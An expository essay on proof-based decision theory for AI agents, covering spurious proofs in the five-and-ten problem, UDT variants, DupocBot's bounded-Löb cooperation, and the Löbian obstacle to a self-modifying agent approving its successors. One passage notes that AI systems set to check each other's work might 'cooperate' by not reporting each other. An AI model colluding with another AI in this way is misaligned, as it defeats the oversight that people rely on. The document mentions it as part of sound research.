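The following agent, simplified from the one in *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014), gets this easy problem wrong. For each action, it goes down a list of outcomes and records the first one that Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove would follow from that action. It then takes the action with the better recorded outcome. It has a halting oracle, so it can always tell whether a proof exists.

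```
order = {5: [5, 10, 0], 10: [0, 5, 10]}

def A():
    for a in (5, 10):
        for u in order[a]:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                value[a] = u
                break
    return the action a with the highest value[a]
```

The derivation uses □P to mean "P is provable in PA" and relies on two derivability conditions, D1 and D2. By D1, if PA proves P, then PA also proves □P. By D2, PA proves that if P → Q and P are both provable, then Q is provable.

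1. From the code of U(), PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5. By D1, PA ⊢ □(A() = 5 → U() = 5).
2. The agent tries outcome 5 first for action 5. So PA proves that the agent records 5 for action 5.
3. Now assume □(A() = 5) and reason inside PA. A() cannot return two values, so D1 and D2 give □(A() ≠ 10).
4. By the principle of explosion, □(A() = 10 → U() = 0).
5. The agent tries outcome 0 first for action 10, so it records 0 for action 10.
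6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
7. Steps 3 to 6 show that PA ⊢ □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A() = 5.

Up to step 7, the argument shows only that if PA proves A() = 5, then A() = 5. Löb's theorem turns that conditional into a proof of A() = 5. PA proves only truths about programs, so the agent takes the $5. PA then proves A() = 10 → U() = 0. This implication is true because the agent does not take the $10, which makes its "if" part false. PA also proves the sensible implication A() = 10 → U() = 10, but the agent stops searching before reaching that one in its list.

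Benson-Tilsen flags the inferences in steps 2 and 5. Each goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof before any rival", which PA can prove only with detailed information about the order of the search. PA can't make this inference for every action, or it could prove A() = 10 in the same way and contradict itself. In the program above, the mirror-image argument fails because the agent has already recorded 5 for action 5 and never checks 0.

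A LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that discussions of the problem often conflate the two claims. Imagine an agent that halts only when it finds a proof of "5 yields 5, and 10 yields 0". It can take the $5 or search forever, but nothing could make it take the $10, so its behaviour is hardly a puzzle about rationality. This seems right about that agent, but the problem remains, because the agent above always halts and could take either note, yet still takes the $5. The objection does show that the failure depends on the particular search, and that knowing one's own source code is not enough to cause it.

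Slepnev built an example without a halting oracle, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Here U() pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program Q hands the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. Q looks for a proof of one sentence only, X:

"If the agent takes action 1, U() = 5, and if it does not, U() ≤ 5."

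Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and U() returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second, because its "if" clause is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent settles for 5 even though the proof is valid.

Q is rigged because it skips the natural proof that the other action pays 10. But a careless design could have the same effect. For example, the branch of U() that pays 10 might do a long calculation first. The natural proof would have to include that calculation and the spurious proof would not, so the spurious proof may be much shorter. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first. cousin_it adds that if the long branch pays 0 instead, a spurious proof may lead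 the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

### What the order of search decides

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when this happens for agents with a halting oracle and a known search order. Each action i has a payoff uᵢ that it would really bring and an outcome fᵢ that the agent tries first. The agent always records either uᵢ or fᵢ. If it recorded anything except uᵢ, PA would have proved two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. PA would then have proved every outcome for that action, so the agent would have recorded fᵢ, the first one it tried.

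Action k *dominates* action i if both uₖ and fₖ are greater than fᵢ (leaving aside the rules for ties). If PA proves that the agent does not take i, the agent records fᵢ for i and a higher value for k, so it does not take i. This argument can be formalized in PA, which gives PA ⊢ □(A() ≠ i) → A() ≠ i, and by Löb's theorem PA proves A() ≠ i. The agent therefore never takes a dominated action, however much utility it would yield. Benson-Tilsen's main theorem implies that the agent takes the best undominated action.

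In the five-and-ten problem, action 5 has u = 5 and f = 5, and both beat the 0 that the agent tries first for action 10. Had the agent tried 10 first for action 10, it would have recorded the true payoff and taken the larger note. But a designer who chose the list for that reason would be using knowledge of the answer. Benson-Tilsen proves that, when the payoffs are not known beforehand, the agent is guaranteed to take the best action only if every action's list begins with the highest possible outcome or with a made-up value higher than any real one. No action can then dominate another. If PA refuted an action, that action would look at least as good as any other, and the agent would take it even though PA had proved that it does not.

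### Taking any action one has ruled out

Vladimir Nesov had earlier proposed building this behaviour into the agent as an explicit rule, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published a proof that it works. The agent has three steps:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has none, give up.
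3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is called "playing chicken with the universe". In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from U()'s code that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box yields $42. Together, the two theorems would imply A() ≠ 1, where 1 is the action of taking one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming PA proves no falsehoods, it proves only the sensible implications, and the agent takes one box.

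The rule also blocks the derivation for the $5 note. Assuming □(A() = 5) still gives □(A() ≠ 10), but an agent with the rule then takes the $10, unless PA is inconsistent. The derivation can no longer get from the assumption to A() = 5, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

Slepnev first wrote that refuting an action would make PA inconsistent, then changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For the first action that the agent checks, consistency is enough. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take this action, PA could also prove that such a proof exists and hence that the agent does take it, which is a contradiction. To reach the same contradiction for a later action, PA would also have to prove that it refutes none of the earlier ones. If PA is consistent, it can't prove this, because it can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. The general argument therefore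 needs the stronger assumption that PA's theorems about such programs are true.

An agent with this rule is a contrary program like the one that defies every prediction it receives, with PA as the predictor. The contrariness does no harm because the rule keeps PA from proving which actions the agent won't take, even though the agent has its own full source code. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that, since PA never refutes A() = a, adding A() = a to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory for every action, and one can treat each theory as a description of the world in which the agent takes that action. The same commenter later found this less impressive, because one could get a similar result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But to make that replacement, one must already have found every copy of the agent in the world.

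Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal.

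However, the rule does not need a halting oracle. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), the agent first searches for proofs until it has proved one implication for each action. Let L be the length of the longest proof it used. The agent then looks for a proof shorter than 10^L that A() ≠ a for some action a. If it finds one, it returns a. Otherwise it returns the action with the best result from the first search.

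Suppose the first search found a spurious proof of A() = 10 → U() = 0. A proof must at least state its conclusion, so L is probably greater than the length of U()'s source code. In a simple world, 10^L characters are then more than enough for the intended proof that taking the $10 yields $10. Together, the two proofs refute A() = 10, and the combined refutation is still short enough for the second search to find. The agent then takes the $10 after PA has proved that it doesn't. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so the first search can't have found the spurious proof. The method would fail in worlds where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones. Slepnev suspected that such worlds exist but had not found one.

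### The protection built into proof-based UDT

Proof-based UDT has no such rule in its code, but its outer loop has the same effect. The loop starts with the best outcome and tries it for every action before considering any worse outcome, which is Benson-Tilsen's safe order.

Soares and Fallenstein give the argument for an agent that runs the algorithm on its own source code. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ a. By explosion, PA also proves that taking *a* leads to the best outcome on the list, so the algorithm returns an action during its first pass. That action can't be *a*, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. It must be another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, and since the agent takes that action, it gets the best outcome. So if the agent gets less than the best, PA has refuted none of its actions, and no implication it relied on came from a refutation.

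One might hope that every implication PA proves about an action it hasn't refuted is a sensible counterfactual. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world in which this is false:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    else:
        return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":
        return 1
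    else:
        return 2
```

PA is consistent, as nearly every logician believes, so action 1 should yield 10. But the following argument can be carried out within PA. Suppose the agent takes action 1. It does so only if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, so PA proves this. PA also proves A() = 1, since the agent's computation can be checked step by step in PA, and hence PA proves U() = 10. But U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent. Therefore PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

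The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA does not refute action 1, because that would require proving that PA lacks a certain proof, which again amounts to PA proving its own consistency. The rule of taking refuted actions is therefore never triggered, and proof-based UDT makes the same choice as this agent. The agent now goes wrong by reasoning "I would do this only if my logic were broken" rather than "I won't do this". The same reasoning causes the Troll Bridge problem, which is usually posed for agents that estimate probabilities.

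### Judging a program other than oneself

The protection depends on the algorithm's answer being the output of the program it judges. Soares and Fallenstein remove it by applying the algorithm to a program that always returns Low. Explosion then lets PA prove that Med yields 3, the payoff of High. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it returns Med, and no contradiction follows because the program still returns Low whatever the algorithm recommends. If the algorithm tries High first, it returns High, but on the basis of the same explosion.

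The blackmail case has the same problem. For a program that always refuses, PA proves that the program doesn't pay. PA therefore also proves that paying leads to the best outcome, so the algorithm may recommend paying.

Slepnev had expected this in 2010, when he warned that his agent could reason about its own options but would fail miserably at reasoning about another agent's. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to define "the best action available to this program". Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means for a program that always returns Low to "choose" High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. If such questions have no answer for a rock, it isn't a mistake for the algorithm to give an odd one. But the algorithm treats a complicated program the same way as the rock whenever PA can work out the program's output.

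### Worlds that proofs do not settle

The algorithm requires a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they offer the algorithm as a definition of a good choice, not as something to run. The algorithm's other limits affect the definition itself.

Proof-based UDT doesn't handle chance. If the payoff depends on a coin toss, PA can't prove that any action leads to a particular outcome, so the algorithm reaches its last line and returns the first action in the list. The natural fix is to compare expected utilities given A() = a, but this brings back the problem of evidential decision theory, because an action that the agent certainly won't take has probability 0. Readers of Slepnev's posts proposed giving the agent a small chance of acting at random. He replied that this works as intended only if all copies of the agent share the same random draw, which requires someone to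 identify the copies.

PA may also be too weak to prove what an action leads to, even when chance plays no part. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to happen when other agents search for proofs about what the algorithm will recommend.

An agent can do badly even when it has a proof for every action. In a game Slepnev described, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, reasons that it will adapt to whatever he writes, and writes 9. The agent then finds a proof in PA that writing 1 earns it $1 and writing anything higher earns it nothing, so it writes 1. It gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.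 The implications it relied on are all correct, but they treat the human's 9 as fixed, when he wrote it only because he expected the agent to give way.

### Bounded search and a program that cooperates with its copy

A real program has to stop searching at some point. H() returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. In *AI cooperation in practice*, an early example, Cousin it considers a similar program that limits the length of the proofs it searches. The program looks for a proof that it returns 1, then 2, then 3. It returns the first of these numbers for which it finds a proof, or 0 if it finds none. Cousin it argues that it returns 1. With unlimited search this would follow from Löb's theorem, but a length limit breaks the theorem's usual proof, which repeatedly replaces a proof of P with a longer proof that P is provable.

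The same question arises for two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, take as their main example a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". For a given number k it reads:

```
def DupocBot_k(opponent):
    if there is a proof, at most k characters long,
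       that opponent(DupocBot_k) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

It is not obvious what this program does against its own copy. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof might seem to require a proof about the other copy's proof, and so on without end, so that both searches end without finding one and both programs defect.

For large k, both agents cooperate. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem due to Andrew Critch. Let P(k) be a family of sentences, one for each number k. Suppose the theory proves, for every large k, that if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k) is true. Then the theory proves P(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. How fast depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the theory itself has to verify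 it.

For DupocBot, let P(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. Then □ₖP(k) → P(k) follows directly from the code, since the program returns C if it finds a short enough proof. The bounded theorem therefore gives a single proof, of fixed length, that P(k) holds for all k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing in that number, which takes about as many characters as k has digits (seven for a limit of a million). As k grows, the finished proof soon fits well within k characters, so each program's search finds it and both return C. The proof doesn't trace what either search does, so the expected regress never arises.

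If the proof system is sound, nobody can exploit DupocBot, since it cooperates only after proving that the opponent does. When DupocBot plays its copy, each player gets 2 in the payoffs used earlier, and neither can do better by switching to another program. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when players choose programs, though not when they choose actions directly. An older program, CliqueBot, also reaches this equilibrium by cooperating only with opponents whose code is identical to its own. DupocBot can also cooperate with an opponent written differently, as long as it finds a short enough proof. This partly addresses the worry about recognising one's own algorithm in unfamiliar code.

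Results of this kind depend on the exact lengths of proofs, which are easy to get wrong in an informal argument. Duclaux and colleagues therefore specify a concrete proof system and write their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Where an outcome depends on an unanswered question about proof length, they state that dependence in the theorem. They also point out that cooperation is not always desirable. If the two programs are AI systems meant to check each other's work, mutual cooperation may mean that neither reports the other.

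DupocBot avoids spurious proofs because it never evaluates what would happen if it acted differently. It only has to prove one unconditional fact about its opponent, and any valid proof of that fact is enough. However, this means it doesn't compare its options. Against a program that always cooperates, DupocBot finds its proof, cooperates and gets 2. Proof-based UDT would prove that defecting yields 3, and defect.

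## Proving a successor safe: the Löbian obstacle

An agent that searches for proofs before it acts can also use them to decide whether to rewrite itself. It installs a new program if it finds a proof that the program would do better than its present one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that works this way and proved that its rewrites are, in a certain sense, the best possible. His proof assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine can't prove this itself, which causes a problem when the new program also relies on proofs.

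### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment by any method the designer likes, and may do so badly. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that penalizes computing time. Quining lets the code contain its own description.

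The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a proof and a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. It is looking for a proof of a *target theorem*, which compares two options at some moment t:

```
utility of running switchprog at t
    >  utility of keeping the current code at t
```

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs switchprog, which may rewrite all of the software, including the searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to prove which is greater. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. Making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

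Schmidhuber's main theorem is that such a machine won't jump at the first small improvement and miss a larger one. The current code would go on searching if kept, and might find a better program later, so the utility of keeping it already includes every future rewrite. A machine that proves the target theorem has therefore proved that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search might find. The proof also accounts for the rewrites that the new program will make, so the machine needs no separate theory of how to improve its self-improvement.

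A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, because he argues that humans can't do much either when no proof of usefulness exists. But humans rely on their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, which a Gödel machine cannot do.

### Early doubts about self-trust

At the 2011 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky asked how an AI could rewrite itself based on what it proves about its own proofs, without losing some of its ability to rewrite itself again. The forum discussion *AI reflection problem* took up the question. Löb's theorem rules out the obvious approach, which is to let the AI assume □P → P for every sentence P.

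Wei Dai had proposed something more modest on a mailing list about seven years earlier. The old system, A1, proves only that the new system, A2, proves the same sentences as A1, not that those sentences are true. This is trivial when A2 is a copy of A1. A forum participant objected that this covers the theorem prover but not the decision rule. To act on such a proof, the AI must be willing to do whatever would be good *if* its own system is consistent. It then can't show that a copy willing to do the same will act well, because it can't prove that the system is consistent.

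Another participant asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. It would in one of Schmidhuber's examples, a world where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward. No later program could earn more, and waiting loses reward, so the machine can prove that it should rewrite itself to just press the lever. But in that world it never has to judge a better reasoner. In harder worlds, the best strategy is uncomputable or can't be proved optimal. For those, the participant found no convincing reason in Schmidhuber's work why the proof search should ever end, and regarded Löb's theorem as only one of many possible obstacles.

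The same participant suggested avoiding self-reference. A fixed searcher would look for proofs and rewrite only a separate program that acts in the world, so it would never have to approve another searcher. But the acting program might tamper with the searcher or destroy its hardware, and a searcher that could foresee this would have to reason about itself.

The discussion also identified why self-approval is harder than ordinary checking. The AI can verify any given proof that its modified self might produce. But before it modifies itself, it has to know that all such proofs will have true conclusions, and it can't check them one by one.

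### Approving what one cannot predict

An agent needs this general knowledge because of the Vingean principle. The agent has to approve a smarter successor without predicting the successor's exact actions, since an agent that could predict them all could take them itself.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make against Kasparov or how he would reply. If they could have worked out its moves at the board, they could have played as well as it did. But they had good reason to run it, because they knew how it searched the tree of possible continuations and could conclude that it would try to win and would be good at it.

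The principle concerns what an agent can work out in the time it has. With enough paper, the programmers could have traced Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but they would only have been running it slowly. The principle also allows partial predictions. For instance, the programmers could be sure that the machine would make only legal moves.

An agent faces the same problem when it decides whether to go on thinking. Arbital describes a chess player considering whether to spend another minute on a move. The player can't know exactly what it will think in that minute, but it wouldn't spend the minute if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

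Standard decision theory hides the problem by assuming logical omniscience. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs and knows that its later self will be rational also knows which optimal policy its later self will follow. It can then predict every action, so it doesn't have to take any of them on trust.

The formal work expresses the Vingean principle as a rule that statements about a successor may mention its actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every action". The parent may base its approval on a proof that "whatever the successor does, it will have proved that action safe", but not on the prediction that "the successor will take action 17, and action 17 is safe". The parent can often prove the general statement by reading the successor's code. If the code sends a command to the motors only after a checker has accepted a proof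 of safety, the statement holds for every command, including those the parent has never considered.

This makes delegating harder than taking advice. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent asking whether a particular action is permitted has only one judgement to assess, while an agent that delegates has to endorse in advance every such judgement the other agent might make.

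### Deriving the obstacle

A parent that knows its successor will have proved its actions safe must still infer that those actions will be safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed that the parent can't make this inference directly if the successor uses the same proof system.

Their agents have a goal G and reason in a theory T, which contains PA and a description of the world. In this derivation, □P means that T proves P. For any action b, the sentence b → G means "if the successor takes action b, then G is achieved". A successor that finds no proof does nothing, and the parent checks separately that doing nothing is harmless.

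1. The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. Building the successor is one of the parent's actions. Let S be the sentence "the parent builds the successor". The parent then needs T ⊢ S → G.
3. The successor has the same rule and uses the same theory, and the parent can prove this from the successor's code. So T ⊢ S → (for every action b, b → □(b → G)). In words, the successor takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
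4. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from there to T ⊢ S → (for every action b, b → G), which says that whatever the successor does will achieve G.
5. For this it needs □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b. The successor's code can't supply this premise, which is about whether T is right and not about what the successor does.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves the premise for a given action b only if T also proves b → G. If T proved it for every action, T would prove that every action achieves G, and the successor's rule would permit all of them.
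7. A parent that trusts T in general needs □P → P for every sentence P, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

The Löbian obstacle is that the parent can't approve the successor even though it knows the successor's code, shares its goal and accepts all its axioms. An outside observer who believes that T proves only truths can see that the successor is safe, but T can't prove this about itself without being inconsistent. The parent could still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, provided T proves that theory sound, but that is a poor way to build a more capable agent.

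Researchers still treat the obstacle as a real limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says it rules out fully certifying a successor, and aims only for approximate trust over a limited period.

### A parent, a successor and two numbers

Suppose that a vault opens if it receives a prime number and locks for good if it receives any other number. The goal is to open it. The successor can send either 91 or 97, and it sends a number only after finding a proof that the number is prime:

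```
def successor():
    for p in all_strings_in_order_of_length():
        for x in (91, 97):
            if p is a PA proof of "x is prime":
                return x
```

The parent also relies on PA, and it has to decide whether to let this program send a number to the vault.

The parent can succeed by checking each action separately. PA proves that 97 is prime, so sending 97 is safe. But 91 is 7 × 13, so the parent has to show that the successor won't send it. It does this by going through every string the successor will try before reaching a proof that 97 is prime, and confirming that none of them is a proof that 91 is prime. PA then proves successor() = 97, and the parent can approve the program. This breaks the Vingean principle, because the parent has repeated the successor's entire search and knows its exact output before running it. Repeating the search is merely wasteful with two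 small numbers, but a parent couldn't do it for a successor that searches much faster than it can.

A general argument would avoid this work. The successor sends a number only if PA proves that the number is prime, so whatever it sends is prime. To carry out this argument in PA, the parent has to prove "if PA proves that x is prime, then x is prime" for both numbers.

For 97, this is easy, because PA already proves that 97 is prime. For 91, the parent would have to prove that PA has no proof of a falsehood, and by Gödel's second theorem, PA can't prove that if it is consistent. So although the parent knows that 91 is composite, it can't prove that the successor will never prove 91 is prime.

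The parent can trust the successor about 97, which it has already worked out for itself. Trusting the successor about 91 would have saved the parent the search, but the parent cannot do so.

The parent could avoid the obstacle by having the successor hand over its proof instead of sending a number. The parent would then check the proof line by line and send 97 itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers such an arrangement, in which the second agent takes no actions and becomes a theorem-proving assistant. But the parent can then act only as fast as it can check proofs.

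### Doing no worse than a default

The obstacle also arises when the agent doesn't have to prove that its goal will be achieved. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) ran into it with a lower standard in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a *fallback policy*, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a *verifier* accepts the proof, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback.

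The designers can argue that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it either follows the fallback or takes an action that T has proved is no worse. This argument assumes that what T proves is true.

Now suppose that the agent is considering a rewrite that would give it a new suggester and a new fallback but keep the same overall design. To show that the rewrite is at least as good as its current fallback, it has to prove three things:

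- The value of the rewrite is the expected value of what the new version will do.
- Following the new fallback after the rewrite is at least as good as following the current one now.
- The new version does at least as well as the new fallback.

Fallenstein and Soares take the first two as given, since they are facts about the environment. The third repeats the designers' argument, but the agent has to make it inside T, which requires the premise that whatever the new version's theory proves about these comparisons is true. If the new version also uses T, and T proves this premise, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. If T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the premise is missing, so the agent's argument fails and the agent can't justify even a small rewrite that leaves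 its reasoning unchanged.

A Gödel machine is nearly the same as this agent, so it can't prove that a new machine using the same theory is sound. The difference is that its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine, and Fallenstein and Soares point out that it also has trouble evaluating this fallback. It can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, carrying on might lead it to accept a faulty proof in favour of any program, perhaps by luck the best one, so it can't prove that switching now is strictly better. Schmidhuber's relaxed version of the target theorem requires only that switching be no worse, but this doesn't obviously help, because carrying on could still be better in the lucky case.

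The machine can still prove that it should become a lever-presser, because no outcome can beat the maximum reward. Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of the searcher looks less straightforward, because if the axioms were inconsistent, a faster search might only reach a disastrous rewrite sooner. A proof that speed is useful must also exclude that case.

### Why start from proofs

Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that the 2013 paper set out to describe a way of making decisions that *tiles*, meaning that an agent that uses it will approve successors that also use it and have the same goal. The post favors proofs over testing because, if every rewrite carries its own independent risk of catastrophe, the risks add up over a long series of rewrites. With a risk of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%.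 A proof adds no new risk at each step as long as its axioms are true, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about code to be useful.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example of why testing may not be enough. Researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this solution in a simulation of only the features that seemed relevant. A more intelligent system might find strategies that its designers never thought to test.

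*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof about the world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. An agent can prove theorems of arithmetic without observing anything, but if its goal concerns its environment, its proofs depend on prior probabilities that somebody chose. The same work adds that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's later versions. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of that code. This reply seems to answer only part of the objection, because whether code is safe to run also depends on the world it runs in.

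A critic commenting on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the formal model mattered. The critic argued that there might be 10^10 equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on one of them would be very unlikely to apply to the system somebody eventually builds. Yudkowsky replied that a definite model lets researchers say exactly what it fails to do. For example, the design with a suggester and a verifier doesn't carry over directly to agents that maximise expected utility, because a proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. In the post, Yudkowsky compares the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a machine is a long way from Deep Blue, but anyone who can't describe it doesn't yet understand the problem Deep Blue solves. He concedes that the comparison may not hold for self-modifying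 AI.

The 2013 paper avoids the obstacle by technical means, but leaves open how probabilistic agents and agents with limited computing power should judge their successors. *Vingean Reflection*, the 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, starts from what a solution would have to achieve. According to the abstract MIRI published, the initial agent's reasoning about its future versions must be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares want formal models that respect the Vingean principle by having the agent reason about its successors in abstract terms. They argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't meet this requirement. They don't expect real agents to act only on proofs, but consider proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

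In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares added another condition, that a good solution must remove the Löbian obstacle without introducing what they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave it and face the same choice again with the same code. If it fully trusts its later reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. The argument needs only enough trust in one's later self, so the problem isn't confined to formal proofs. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses ZFC from having this trust, so the agent can't justify waiting and presses the button.

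## Ways around the Löbian obstacle and what each gives up

The Löbian obstacle arises when a parent tries to infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has proved this action safe" and both agents use the same theory. Most attempts to avoid it change either the agents' theories or what the parent must prove before approving a successor.

Benja Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) introduced a simple game that shows how several of them work. The player starts with a score of one. In each round an opponent, Professor Quirrell, shows the player a computer program, and the player can take the winnings and stop, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, that program takes the player's place in the next round. Quirrell wants the player to self-destruct, so the player should double only on a *safe* program, meaning that neither it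 nor any program that could take over after it would self-destruct. Doubling on a program stands for approving a successor. The game doesn't address which of two safe programs is better.

### A chain of weaker theories

Let PA(0) be Peano Arithmetic. Let PA(n+1) be PA(n) together with, for every sentence C, the axiom "if PA(n) proves C, then C". Fallenstein defines a player for each level, where N is some enormous fixed number:

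```
def AI_n(p):
    if "p is safe" is among the first N theorems of PA(n):
        double
    else:
        take the winnings
```

AI_7 doubles when Quirrell shows it AI_6. PA(7) proves from the code that AI_6 never self-destructs and doubles only on programs that PA(6) proves safe. The added axioms imply that those programs are safe, so AI_6 is safe. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the axioms of PA(7) are about proofs in PA(6), not PA(7). For the same reason, AI_7 can't approve a copy of itself by this argument.

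This approach limits the number of successors because every approval uses up a level. An agent that starts with PA(100) can have 100 successors in a row, for 101 agents in all. The last one relies on plain PA and can't approve another agent that does. Starting higher doesn't remove the limit. An agent with the axioms of every PA(n) can choose a first successor at level one billion, but it has to choose some level, and the countdown starts there. Each successor also accepts less mathematics than its parent, which works against an agent's attempt to improve itself.

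### One theory with an unspecified level

Fallenstein's way to stop the countdown is to use a single theory that one can read as any level of the chain. The technique is called *parametric polymorphism*, after a feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code work for many types of data. The proof in the 2012 post contained a mistake, which Fallenstein acknowledged in a note at the top. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on the Löbian obstacle has a later version. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number, and this axiom for every formula φ:

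**If T_κ proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).**

T_κ is the resulting theory, so the axioms refer to proofs in the theory they belong to. The diagonal lemma makes this possible.

In Quirrell's game, the changed approval rule is to double on p if T_κ proves "p is safe for κ steps", meaning that no series of at most κ rounds starting with p ends in self-destruction. An agent A with this rule can approve itself:

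1. From the code, T_κ proves that A never self-destructs, and that A doubles on p only if T_κ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ = 0, there is nothing to show, because every program is safe for 0 steps.
3. If κ > 0, the new axiom implies that every program A doubles on is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. A's own round and the κ − 1 safe steps after it make κ safe steps, so T_κ proves that A is safe for κ steps.

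The argument doesn't depend on how many theorems A searches, so A can also approve a version of itself that searches many more, and the line of successors never has to end.

If the axiom let T_κ infer φ(κ) from the provability of φ(κ), Löb's theorem would make T_κ inconsistent. But the axiom yields only φ(κ − 1), and only when κ > 0, which T_κ can't prove. If it could, it would also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

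Someone outside the theory can check by induction that its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their "if" part is false. If the axioms hold for κ = n, everything T_κ proves is true for κ = n, which is what the axioms require for κ = n + 1. So if T_κ proves a program safe for κ steps, the program is safe for any number of steps.

The method gives up that last conclusion, which the agent can't reach in general. It certifies safety only for an unspecified number of steps, and each approval uses one. That is enough for a requirement that can fail only at some definite step, such as never self-destructing. It doesn't directly suit a goal like getting a button pressed eventually, because no finite number of steps without a press counts as failure. Fallenstein found the proof too closely tied to the rounds of the game to be elegant, and wasn't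 sure that its main idea would still work for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Approving only what one would do oneself

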